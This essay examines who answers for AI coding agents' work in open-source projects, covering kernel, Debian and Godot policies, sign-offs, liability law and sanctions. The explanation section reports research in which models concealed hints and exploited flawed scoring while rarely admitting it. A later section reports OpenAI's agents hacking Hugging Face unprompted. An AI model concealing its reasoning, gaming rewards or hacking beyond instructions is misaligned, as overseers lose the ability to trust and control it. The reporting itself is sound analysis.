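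Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and people at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but it won't be in the log entry that stays with the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, objects that people who later find a terrible defect won't easily be able to tell whether AI introduced it. They could still search the mailing list's archive, but that takes longer and works only if the submitter mentioned the AI. The post also claims that hiding which parts AI wrote would make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. That probably goes too far, because the people who wrote the rest of the kernel still have rights in their own work.

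The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, recommends nearly the opposite. According to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work*, it calls disclosure a moral imperative and wants the log of each change to record the AI system's name, version and role in a form that software can read. It also wants contributors to keep their prompts and publish them with the code. This would be much more useful to anyone tracing a fault, but like the kernel's tag, it depends on contributors being honest.

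The developers of Debian, a Linux-based operating system built largely by volunteers, voted in August 2026 to encourage disclosure without requiring it. Debian's rules and the kernel's still make the person who submits a change answerable for it. That person's identity is the most important thing to disclose, and it is also easier to check, because a maintainer can write to them and see whether they reply.

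### Standards of conduct

Standards of conduct protect users from bad changes and maintainers from wasted work. They are probably the easiest rules for an AI contributor to follow, because meeting them takes only skill.

The kernel's rules for assistants show how detailed such standards can be. Before starting, an assistant must read all the documentation on how to contribute, rather than rely on fragments found by keyword search. If it finds what looks like a nontrivial bug, it must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and stop if the bug isn't real. Otherwise it must write a fix, build it and check that it works. If the fix fails, it must drop it and try another. It must then describe the problem and the solution, identify the right maintainers, and clearly state anything it couldn't build, test or reproduce. It must leave the result for a person to review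 and never send anything itself.

Some of these rules are stricter than the project's rules for people. Someone who finds a bug in the kernel can report it without knowing how to fix it, but an assistant has to supply a fix. The kernel's developers explain that an assistant that can find a bug can almost always fix it. It seems reasonable to ask more of a builder that can do more with little effort. The developers also require assistants to say what they haven't tested, because maintainers have been losing too much time to unverified reports.

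An assistant that skips the reproducer doesn't suffer for it, but maintainers may ignore the report. The operator wants her patch accepted, so she has a reason to make the assistant follow the steps. The rule works mainly through her, and in this sense a standard can bind an AI even if the AI has no stake in the outcome.

Some projects hold AI-written code to the same standard as human code, some hold it to a stricter one, and others don't accept it.

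Debian's developers chose the same standard in August. They had debated the matter earlier in the year without reaching a decision, as Brockmeier described in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (2026). They judge a contribution as they always have, whatever produced it, and the submitter has to read, test and correct a model's output before submitting it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* also describes two rules aimed at risks that AI increases. Contributors may not give confidential material, such as undisclosed security bugs, to an outside AI service without explicit permission. Anyone planning automated work in bulk, such as filing hundreds of bug reports, should discuss it beforehand and name a person who will answer for it.

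The kernel's developers start from the same standard but let each maintainer depart from it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the Linux kernel documentation, allows a maintainer to treat an AI-generated patch like any other, ask for extra tests, give it lower priority than human work, or reject it outright. Contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of a patch a tool generated. The stated reason is that reviewers' time is scarce and tools can greatly increase the number of patches.

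The team behind Godot, a free video game engine, chose a near-ban on AI contributions. Its July 2026 rules exclude autonomous agents, substantial AI-generated code, and "vibe coding", in which someone has an AI write a program without studying the result. Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* reports that volunteers were overwhelmed by poor pull requests and found them demoralising, because the person behind one often had no interest in learning and an agent couldn't discuss the merits of different approaches. The NetBSD operating system project treats all AI-generated code as tainted, partly because of licensing doubts that better tests wouldn't remove.

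The Conservancy's recommendations fall between these. It accepts AI-assisted work but recommends that contributors spend substantial time reviewing it first. It recommends that projects accept work no person has vetted only in areas set aside for it. It also asks projects that forbid AI to respond to AI-assisted submissions as courteously as they would to a beginner's inadequate first patch.

Godot's rules would be hard to defend if the only issue were whether the code works. According to Help Net Security, the security company OX Security analysed more than 300 repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools, and found that the models' code was no worse line for line than people's; the problem was how much of it there was. But Godot's volunteers also review code to teach newcomers, some of whom may become maintainers. An hour spent on a beginner's clumsy patch can benefit the project for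 years, while the same hour on an agent's patch may improve only that patch. Somebody at the Linux summit half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and the maintainer Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

A project can therefore hold all code to the same standard and still give its human contributors more attention. But Godot's ban on substantial AI code mostly restricts contributors who are honest about using AI, because reviewers can't reliably tell from the code whether a person or a model wrote it. Torvalds would instead give low priority to patches from people who don't know the kernel or how to use the tools. This addresses the real problem more directly, but a maintainer may need some time with a contributor to find out what they know.

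### Review

Review is meant to catch mistakes the builder missed. The builder has to understand objections and respond to them until the review ends. A coding agent can often do this, so a project can require agents as well as people to revise their work.

Reviewers also want to discuss the change with someone who understands it. The kernel's guidelines require submitters to be ready to answer comments, and Godot's team bans AI-generated text in conversations between people. Some contributors paste a maintainer's questions into a chatbot and send back whatever it writes. The maintainer could have asked the chatbot herself, and she still doesn't know whether the contributor can help when the code breaks.

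Banning all AI text could be hard on contributors who struggle with English. The kernel's guidelines are less strict. Contributors needn't mention that a tool corrected their spelling or grammar, but they should say so if it translated a patch description.

An AI bot called Sashiko now reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. In *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026) reports that it finds real bugs but also invents some, for instance by confidently describing a processor feature that doesn't exist. Tabba thinks an invented bug like this is worse than a missed one, because it is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. That may be true if only the maintainer's time matters, but it's less convincing when the missed bug lets somebody break into millions of phones.

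The kernel's developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out made-up claims, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). This should help when the models make different mistakes, and it reduces the risk of a model favouring its own work. It will help less if all the models learned the same falsehood about a rare processor.

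AI review is useful, but it cannot replace a person's approval, because someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and answer for that decision. Godot's rules now require a person to review and approve every change before merging. Debian's developers consider it outside normal practice to upload AI-generated material without appropriate human review.

It is hard to make sure that human review happens. Help Net Security points out that Debian relies entirely on human review to address the risks of AI, and that reading and testing are among the first things people cut when there is too much code. That fits the earlier finding that most agent pull requests had no recorded human review. A project that requires a person to review everything should also limit how much each contributor can submit. Otherwise, reviewers will probably read less carefully to keep up.

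### Sign-off

Every kernel patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and names the contributor. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the kernel's developers adopted in 2004. The year before, a company called SCO had sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. Since then, anyone who submits a patch has had to certify one of three things:

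- She wrote it, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- She based it on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, a suitable licence covers.
- Somebody else who certified the same thing gave it to her, and she hasn't changed it.

She also agrees that the record of her contribution will remain public.

The Linux kernel documentation bars AI agents from adding a sign-off line to a patch because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and add their own sign-off.

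Signing off, like promising or apologising, is what philosophers call a speech act, an action someone performs by saying or writing something. Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that speech acts normally commit the speaker to particular people. If an engineer tells a shopkeeper that card payments will work again by noon, she owes it to him to be right, or at least to have good reason to think so. Likewise, a contributor who signs off gives the project her word about where the code came from.

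An agent probably couldn't commit itself by adding the same sign-off line. An actor who says "I do" in a play hasn't married anyone, because the words commit a speaker only in the right circumstances. If today's agents can't take on commitments, their sign-offs would commit nobody, even though they would look the same as a person's.

Löhr disagrees with this view of chatbots. He argues that we can describe what they do only in terms such as "state" and "promise", which imply that somebody has made a commitment. Suppose a chatbot promises to find a vegan recipe and then suggests lasagne with beef. The user has a complaint about a broken promise, but the chatbot doesn't seem able to answer for it and nobody else made the promise. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He rejects the common solution of treating the chatbot as speaking for its owner. He concludes that either chatbots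 don't really speak or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

The way we describe a conversation is weak evidence about who is bound by it, since we also say that a ticket machine refused our card. Even if we broadened the idea of responsibility to include agents, a project would gain little from an agent's sign-off, because calling the agent responsible wouldn't make its word any more reliable. If another company claimed that its code was in the kernel, the developers would want to ask the signer where the patch came from and hold her to what she certified.

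The solution that Löhr rejects may work better for sign-offs than for conversation. American law already allows a company's software to make contracts that bind the company, even if no employee looked at the particular deal. A project could similarly treat an agent's sign-off as its operator's. But the signer of the certificate vouches for where the code came from, as well as promising to accept the consequences, and an operator who hasn't looked at the patch can't vouch for its origin.

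Even a careful human signer has this problem to some extent. A model may reproduce code it learned from a project with a restrictive licence. A signer who reviews the code can test whether it works, but she usually can't find out whether the model copied it, because nothing in the output shows this. In August 2025, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described the worry that accepting such code could expose the kernel to another lawsuit like SCO's. Only the second of the three options is limited to the best of her knowledge, and it covers earlier work she knows she used. So when she signs for AI-written code, she is partly accepting a risk she can't assess.

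Debian's developers take no position on whether anyone can own the copyright in a model's output, but they still require a suitable licence for everything they distribute. Because widely used models were trained on copyleft code, the Conservancy thinks it safest to release everything under copyleft licences, which require modified versions to stay under the same terms.

Academic journals also reserve this kind of commitment for people. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which require an author to have contributed substantially, helped draft or revise the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. An AI might meet the first two conditions, but the ICMJE says chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The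 Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Both committees expect human authors to disclose their use of AI.

Journals often list authors who died before publication and can no longer answer for their work. Editors could reply that these authors, unlike an AI, took responsibility for their work while they were alive. But the practice suggests that readers can manage without an answer from every contributor, as long as somebody can answer for the whole paper.

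The ICMJE's idea of accountability could also help people who sign for AI-written code. Authors agree to ensure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, including parts someone else produced. An engineer who hasn't followed every line of a large AI-written change could honestly promise the same. This is weaker than what the kernel's developers demand, but she is more likely to be able to keep the promise.

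### Explanation

People ask a builder to explain a fault so that they can fix it and decide whether to trust the builder's other work. An agent can usually report what happened, because its logs show which files it opened, what it changed and which tests it ran. The kernel's developers already require a small part of this reporting when they tell assistants to state what they couldn't test. Finding out *why* an agent did something is much harder.

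One way to test whether a model accurately explains its answers is to influence an answer and see whether the explanation mentions the influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

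Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had presumably learned this explanation from people but developed its own method through practice, and nothing had made the two agree.

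These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more candid. Some evidence about hard tasks is also more encouraging. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when they had to work through a problem in writing to solve it. Long coding jobs often require this kind of written reasoning, so the notes an agent makes while working probably deserve more trust than the account it gives a week later.

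Suppose Sumner had asked Claude why it chose 64 for Bun's block size. Claude might have answered that 64 suits the way processors read memory, which sounds sensible but may have had nothing to do with the choice. A note written at the time that marked the number as a placeholder would be much better evidence.

Maintainers can also test an explanation by removing the reason the agent gives and running the task again. If the ticket site's agent says it left the receipts folder open so emailed links would work without a login, maintainers can repeat the task several times without asking for emailed links. If the agent still leaves the folder open, the links probably weren't the reason. The test isn't conclusive, since the agent could have had two reasons, but it is better than taking the agent's word.

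A maintainer can accept a sound design choice based on any good argument for it, even one the agent made up afterwards. She needs the agent's real reason when the choice was a mistake and she wants to predict where else the agent has made it.

The duty to justify a change has to remain with a person. The kernel's guidelines require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and they allow maintainers to reject a patch without detailed review if the contributor can't. Contributors can still learn from the AI. LinuxStans reports that in October 2026 Torvalds used AI tools to make sense of buggy code that he found too obscure to follow. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. He didn't have to rely on the model's explanation, because the tests could have shown that it was wrong. A contributor who only repeats a model's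 explanation has no such check and may be unable to answer questions that the explanation doesn't cover.

In the table, an AI contributor counts as bound by a rule if a project can require it to follow the rule and check whether it did.

| Rule | Purpose | What it requires of a builder | Can it bind an AI contributor? | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose who you are | Shows who made a change and whom to ask about it | A lasting identity | Yes, but the operator can remove the label | Put a person's name on the change and describe how she used AI |
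| 2. Meet the standards of conduct | Protects users and saves maintainers' time | Control, knowledge and sensitivity to reasons | Yes | Check that the agent followed the standards before submitting its work |
| 3. Accept review | Catches mistakes and teaches newcomers | The ability to understand objections and respond to them | Yes, for revising the code | Discuss the change with reviewers, and have a person approve it |
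| 4. Sign off | Gives the project somebody's word that the change is lawful and that she stands behind it | Ownership of commitments, and persistence | No | Review the change and sign for it |
| 5. Explain on request | Helps people find faults and decide whom to trust | Records to report what happened, and ownership of commitments to justify it | Yes for reporting, no for justifying | Defend the change, and check the agent's account against logs and tests |

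## Deciding which people answer for the AI's work

An agent that leaves a folder of customers' receipts open to the public can usually close it within minutes, but that is only part of repair, the sixth rule. If a thief has used the receipts to trick customers out of money, somebody has to compensate them, and the agent has no money. People also have to do the other things the agent can't, such as signing off on a change and justifying it.

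On the ticket site, four parties could plausibly take responsibility: the engineer who set the agent to work, the colleague who reviewed its change, the company that owns the site, and the company that trained the model. Splitting the cost equally would be simple, but the reviewer would pay as much as the company whose deadline left her five minutes to review the change.

### Four tests for a leaked receipt

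All four could have prevented the leak in some way, so the more useful question is how cheaply each could have done it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose agents leave a sensitive folder open on one site in fifty each year, and a leak costs $60,000. The expected harm is $1,200 per site per year. If an hour of checking costs $100 and would have caught the mistake, the people who run the site were careless to skip it.

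The model developer can't inspect every customer's folders, but it may be able to train the model to cause fewer leaks. If 2,000 sites use the model and $500,000 of extra training would halve the leaks, the training would prevent $1.2 million of harm in one year. So the developer may have been careless too, though the training would prevent less harm if most sites already checked their folders.

Someone who could have prevented a fault may not have known that they needed to. The engineer knew the folder held receipts. The developer had never heard of the folder but could have measured how often its model makes this kind of mistake. The test has to include what people should have found out, because otherwise an operator could avoid blame by never reading her agent's work.

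Who gained from the AI's work matters because those who save money through fast, cheap work shouldn't leave others to pay for its faults. A volunteer maintainer who accepts a patch gains very little, which is a good reason not to make her pay for any faults in it, though she may still owe people an explanation.

Finally, ability to pay matters because a customer who has lost $3,000 gets nothing from a claim against somebody with no savings. But it isn't enough to make someone liable, or customers could claim against any wealthy stranger. This test should only help choose among people who already qualify under another test.

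| Party | Could have prevented it? | Knew enough? | Gained? | Can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran the agent | Yes, by checking who could open the folder | Knew what was in it | Saved some time | Not much |
| Reviewer | Only if she had time to look | Knew what the change showed her | Hardly | Not much |
| Company that owns the site | Yes, by requiring a check and allowing time for it | Knew what data it held | Most | Yes, perhaps through insurance |
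| Model developer | Partly, through training | Knew the model's habits, or could have | A fee | Yes |

The first two tests are mainly about blame and the last two mainly about payment, so they may identify different people. In this case, the company should pay its customers promptly, then try to recover part of the money from the developer if the model was known to make this mistake. The engineer should explain the change and make sure the fix works. The reviewer should answer for what she could have noticed in the time she had.

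The answer is different for a volunteer project. An outsider who submits a faulty patch from an agent should correct it or help remove it, and the maintainers should warn users. Usually nobody in the project can afford to compensate users, and free software licences typically disclaim liability. A company that sells a product built on the free code is much better able to compensate its own customers.

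### Terms of service that make the customer responsible

AI companies have mostly written their terms so that customers, rather than the companies themselves, answer for the AI's work. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents, as they stood in February 2026, from nine providers of coding tools: OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon, JetBrains, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph and Google. Customers usually own the output and are responsible for checking it. GitHub's terms, for instance, make users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions, including any that break the law or infringe somebody's rights.

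Some providers also require customers to indemnify them, which means covering their losses if somebody sues. Replit's terms require this for any loss that results from the customer's use of its platform. Cursor's require it only for losses from unauthorised use, legal violations and content the customer submitted. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Somebody who built a small shop with a personal subscription could therefore recover only a small fraction of a $60,000 loss from Anthropic.

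OpenAI protects its enterprise customers against some claims over output, unless they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This condition is sensible because it rewards customers for precautions only they can take. But one of the biggest AI companies has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

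Treude points out that these terms treat whatever an agent does as use by the customer, however little the customer directed it. That is reasonable when a programmer accepts one line at a time, but harder to defend when an agent has worked overnight on its own plan. The customer still knows her own site best, so it makes sense for her to check the receipts folder. But only the developer can fix a habit that affects thousands of sites, and the terms remove much of its financial reason to do so.

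The terms bind only the provider and its customer, though. Someone who bought a concert ticket never agreed to Cursor's terms and doesn't lose any claim because of them. The terms mostly determine which company ends up bearing the cost of compensating her.

### Approvals that don't show whether anyone checked

If customers have a duty to check an agent's work, a project should be able to find out afterwards whether they did. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, looked for evidence of this in 121 archived documents. These covered four coding agents (GitHub's, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) and GitHub's controls over changes, and included 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result, they recorded who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

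The study found no record that would show a customer had done the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change. Findings of this type are fragile. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was missing from the documents and refuted five, and the revised version has not been peer reviewed. Still, it makes sense that the record would be missing, because a reviewer clicks "approve" in the same way whether or not they have read anything.

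This was a problem before agents existed. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% of which were about defects. Another study they cite found that, in three software projects, the parts reviewed by few people had more faults after release.

The new difficulty is that the approval may not come from a person. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and approves those whose risk is below a threshold somebody set earlier. Of the other three tools, two require a person to act before a merge and one only advises it. A company that uses automatic approval has decided how much risk to accept without a human reviewer, so whoever set the threshold should answer for the changes that pass under it.

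Projects can improve the record with little effort by asking reviewers to note what they tried. "Tried to open the receipts folder while logged out and was denied access" is much better evidence than a green tick. A dishonest reviewer could invent such a note, but it is specific enough that somebody could expose the lie by repeating the test.

### When the reviewer becomes the scapegoat

Putting a person's name on every change may only provide somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Farrag and Saber summarise the idea, the nearest human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure that she had little power to prevent. People blame the reviewer for not being careful enough, which protects the reputation of the company and its technology.

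Programmers seem willing to take responsibility. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied the writings of four well-known programmers who took up coding agents early, then surveyed a wider group in 2026. One of the four, Peter Steinberger, created OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib incident. The early adopters let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives but made the decisions about architecture themselves, and they firmly believed that humans were accountable. By 2026 agents were doing far more of the work, but people still held themselves accountable for it.

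The study was exploratory, and its survey isn't presented as representative of programmers in general. Accepting responsibility for code in a survey is also different from bearing the consequences of a leak. Still, the answers suggest that a rule making people answer for AI-written code would match how many respondents already see their job.

But people can accept responsibility for more than they can control. Ververs and colleagues cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which a quarter of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled (30% reported that it had fallen). Suppose a reviewer used to spend two hours a day on 20 changes, or six minutes on each. If the number of changes doubles and her hours stay the same, she has three minutes for each and will probably miss more, even if she is just as careful. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’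 Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a Senate hearing that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies then use other AI systems to watch the agents.

The objection is good, but it concerns who carries the blame and doesn't support exempting people in general. If the reviewer had three minutes because her manager set a quota of 40 changes, the manager should answer for the errors she couldn't catch in that time. A fair project would give reviewers enough time, let them see what the agent was asked to do, and let them refuse a change without damaging their careers. If any of these is missing, her signature shows little more than that she was the last person in the chain.

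Lack of time shouldn't excuse people who overload themselves. Someone who sends a volunteer project fifty patches in a weekend can't complain that she had no time to read them, because she could have sent fewer.

### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

Nguyen and colleagues think an arrangement can have a worse problem than blaming the wrong person, which is that nobody in it is able to answer for what happens. They call such an arrangement constitutively unaccountable. Most earlier writers treated gaps in accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove, but no effort will make anyone in this kind of arrangement accountable unless the arrangement itself changes.

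The researchers drew up a list of 20 conditions that produce such arrangements, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. The conditions include people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, oversight that erodes over time, and talk that shields companies by exaggerating what their AI can do. Some organisations benefit from this and have little wish to change it. The researchers turned each condition into a question that an auditor could ask about a real system, and they found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw. They were particularly struck that the software was the only party anybody could identify in the matplotlib incident.

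One way to test the claim is to change a single feature of the case and see whether somebody could then answer for the agent's work. Suppose matplotlib had required agents' operators to give a verified name and address. Most of the 17 conditions would remain, since OpenClaw would be just as opaque and would have just as many contributors. But the maintainers could have written to the operator the same afternoon, demanded an explanation and banned her. Even without such a rule, the operator's anonymity only delayed accountability.

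Nguyen and colleagues can accept all of this, because they say that accountability may become possible once the arrangement changes. But that makes their claim weaker than it sounds. Effort fails "regardless" only if changing the arrangement doesn't count as effort, and a project would try that change first. The score of 17 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A company whose named employee uses an agent under supervision might score nearly as high, even though everyone would know whom to ask.

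The list is still useful as a check before a project lets agents in. It also shows who can answer for an arrangement that makes nobody responsible, namely whoever set it up or kept it going. A platform owner that accepts work from anonymous agents should take on the duties their operators would otherwise have had, including paying to put things right.

### What injured users can claim now

The United States doesn't yet have a nationwide rule specific to AI agents, so injured users must rely mostly on negligence and product liability. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* the requirements of each, as lawyers described them to a congressional audience in October. Negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Product liability applies if the AI system counts as a product and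 is defective or lacks adequate warnings.

Customers of the ticket site might struggle to prove they were injured. If nobody read a customer's receipts, that customer may have suffered no harm that a court would compensate. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a band that lost sales when the checkout page failed would probably have to rely on its contract with the site.

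Whether software is a product is also unsettled. Dickinson Wright mentions a 2025 case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward without deciding whether the company was liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

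Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of her case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were partly at fault. The law leaves courts to divide the blame among the people involved. The ticket company, for example, couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that it had tested the agent carefully or that the developer had hidden a known defect.

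Courts outside California may well reach the same result. Dickinson Wright explains that lawyers generally regard a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't treat its AI agent as a disobedient employee. A former Federal Trade Commission official said at the October panel that lawyers are going after companies rather than their models.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

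Hacking is harder to deal with because the main federal law against it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without anyone at OpenAI having told them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that accounts of the breach would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, says in the article that he wouldn't use the Act as it stands to bring such a charge. Another lawyer in the article, Elimu Kajunju, thinks only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance, since everyone now knows that agents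 can do it.

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change what prosecutors have to prove. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either one. Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of big AI companies.

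Despite the headline, the agents themselves wouldn't be liable for anything. The rule for developers combines two of the tests above, applying to those who knew enough and could have prevented the harm. The rule for operators is less clear, because recklessness normally means ignoring a risk you are aware of. If the *agent* has to be reckless, a court would first have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk. Two days earlier, Hawley had written in a newspaper article that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That version is much easier to apply, because it depends only on what the person did.

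The bill hasn't become law. Graham (2026) reported its introduction in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on the day of the announcement. By mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, so the bill's prospects are doubtful.

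Even if it passes, it will do little about the ordinary faults of AI-built platforms. An agent left the receipts folder open, and Claude limited how many names Bun could store, but neither fault involved hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act might reach further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

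### Paying regardless of fault

Except for parts of product liability, these rules leave a victim with nothing if everyone was careful. Strict, or no-fault, liability would close this part of the responsibility gap by making somebody pay anyway. A5607, a bill before the New Jersey legislature, would apply it to chatbots, making a provider pay for a user's injury even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care in the design and distribution of the chatbot", in the wording quoted by Landes in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. The bill passed its first committee on 19 October and went to another.

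Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the companies hoping to earn vast revenues from AI should carry its risks, which now fall on everybody else. Another argument for strict liability is that it could discourage companies from merging changes that do more harm than they are worth. Suppose an agent causes a serious fault in one change out of a thousand even when everybody is careful, and each fault costs users $6,000. A company that merges 10,000 changes a year then causes about $60,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing because it was careful, so liability gives it no reason to merge fewer changes. Under strict liability, it would pay the whole amount and might decide that some of those changes weren't worth making.

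Fairness is a strong reason not to punish people who did nothing wrong, but a weaker reason not to make them pay, at least if they run a business. A company can treat the expected $60,000 as a cost like rent and include it in its prices, whereas a single customer can't plan for losing her savings.

Imposing the same rule on volunteers would be a serious mistake. A student who gives away a charting library cannot raise prices to cover claims, and one large claim could ruin her. Most volunteers would sensibly stop publishing code. The rule would work better if it applied to whoever sells the finished service and let that seller recover money from the developer of a defective model.

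Insurance makes such a rule affordable. In the earlier example, an insurer would charge the ticket site at least $1,200 a year to cover leaks, plus the insurer's own costs. The insurer would probably charge much less if somebody checked the folders, so the site would have a reason to check them even if no regulator required it. According to Keith, the October panel also discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which deals with accidents at nuclear power plants. Insurers would struggle to set prices at first, because they have little experience of agents' faults and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

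### An AI with its own assets

Christian List proposes backing an AI's responsibility with assets or insurance, which goes further than insuring the people around it. Customers of the ticket site would claim against the agent itself, somewhat as they would against a company, and be paid from the money set aside for it.

This would spare victims from having to find out which of four people was at fault. It could also help when nobody can find the operator, as in the first week of the matplotlib incident, if agents couldn't start work without proof of cover. The law could do this without deciding whether an AI is responsible for anything. For centuries courts have heard claims against ships, and sold the ships to pay those claims, without thinking that the ships had done wrong.

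Giving an AI legal standing could protect the companies behind it from liability. Suppose a developer gives an agent $50,000 of its own and the agent causes a $300,000 leak. If customers can claim only against the agent, they lose $250,000 that they might otherwise have recovered from the developer or the site's owner. Companies already limit their losses by putting risky business into subsidiaries with few assets, and an agent would do the same job for less money because it needs no office or staff. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own bad advice to a passenger. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable for the chatbot's advice.

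A law could avoid this by letting customers claim against the people and companies for whatever the agent's assets don't cover. But then the agent's legal standing would achieve very little, because an ordinary insurance policy in the owner's name would pay the same customers the same amount.

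## Choosing sanctions and checking that they work

The seventh rule, accepting sanctions, is partly meant to prevent repeat violations, since compensating customers for one leaked receipt doesn't stop an agent from exposing another folder. A project can refuse an AI contributor's work or block its account, as it can with a person. The AI's operator can also rewrite its instructions, and the model developer can retrain it, neither of which is possible with a human contributor.

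### What each sanction is for

People impose sanctions for five main reasons: protection (keeping the offender from doing more harm), deterrence (making misconduct not worthwhile for her or anyone tempted to copy her), correction (changing how she works), moral communication (telling her and everyone watching that she did wrong), and retribution (giving her what she deserves, whether or not any good comes of it). Banning an engineer for merging untested code may serve several of these purposes at once, so a project rarely has to say which one it intended.

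With an AI contributor, a measure that serves one purpose often does nothing for another.

| Measure | Who can take it | Does it protect users? | Whom does it deter? | Does it correct the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject its work | Maintainers | From that change only | The operator, slightly | Perhaps, but only until the session ends |
| Suspend its account | Maintainers or the hosting site | Until it gets another account | The operator, if accounts are hard to get | No |
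| Narrow its permissions | Maintainers or operator | Yes, even from faults nobody foresaw | Hardly anyone | No, it only limits what the agent can do |
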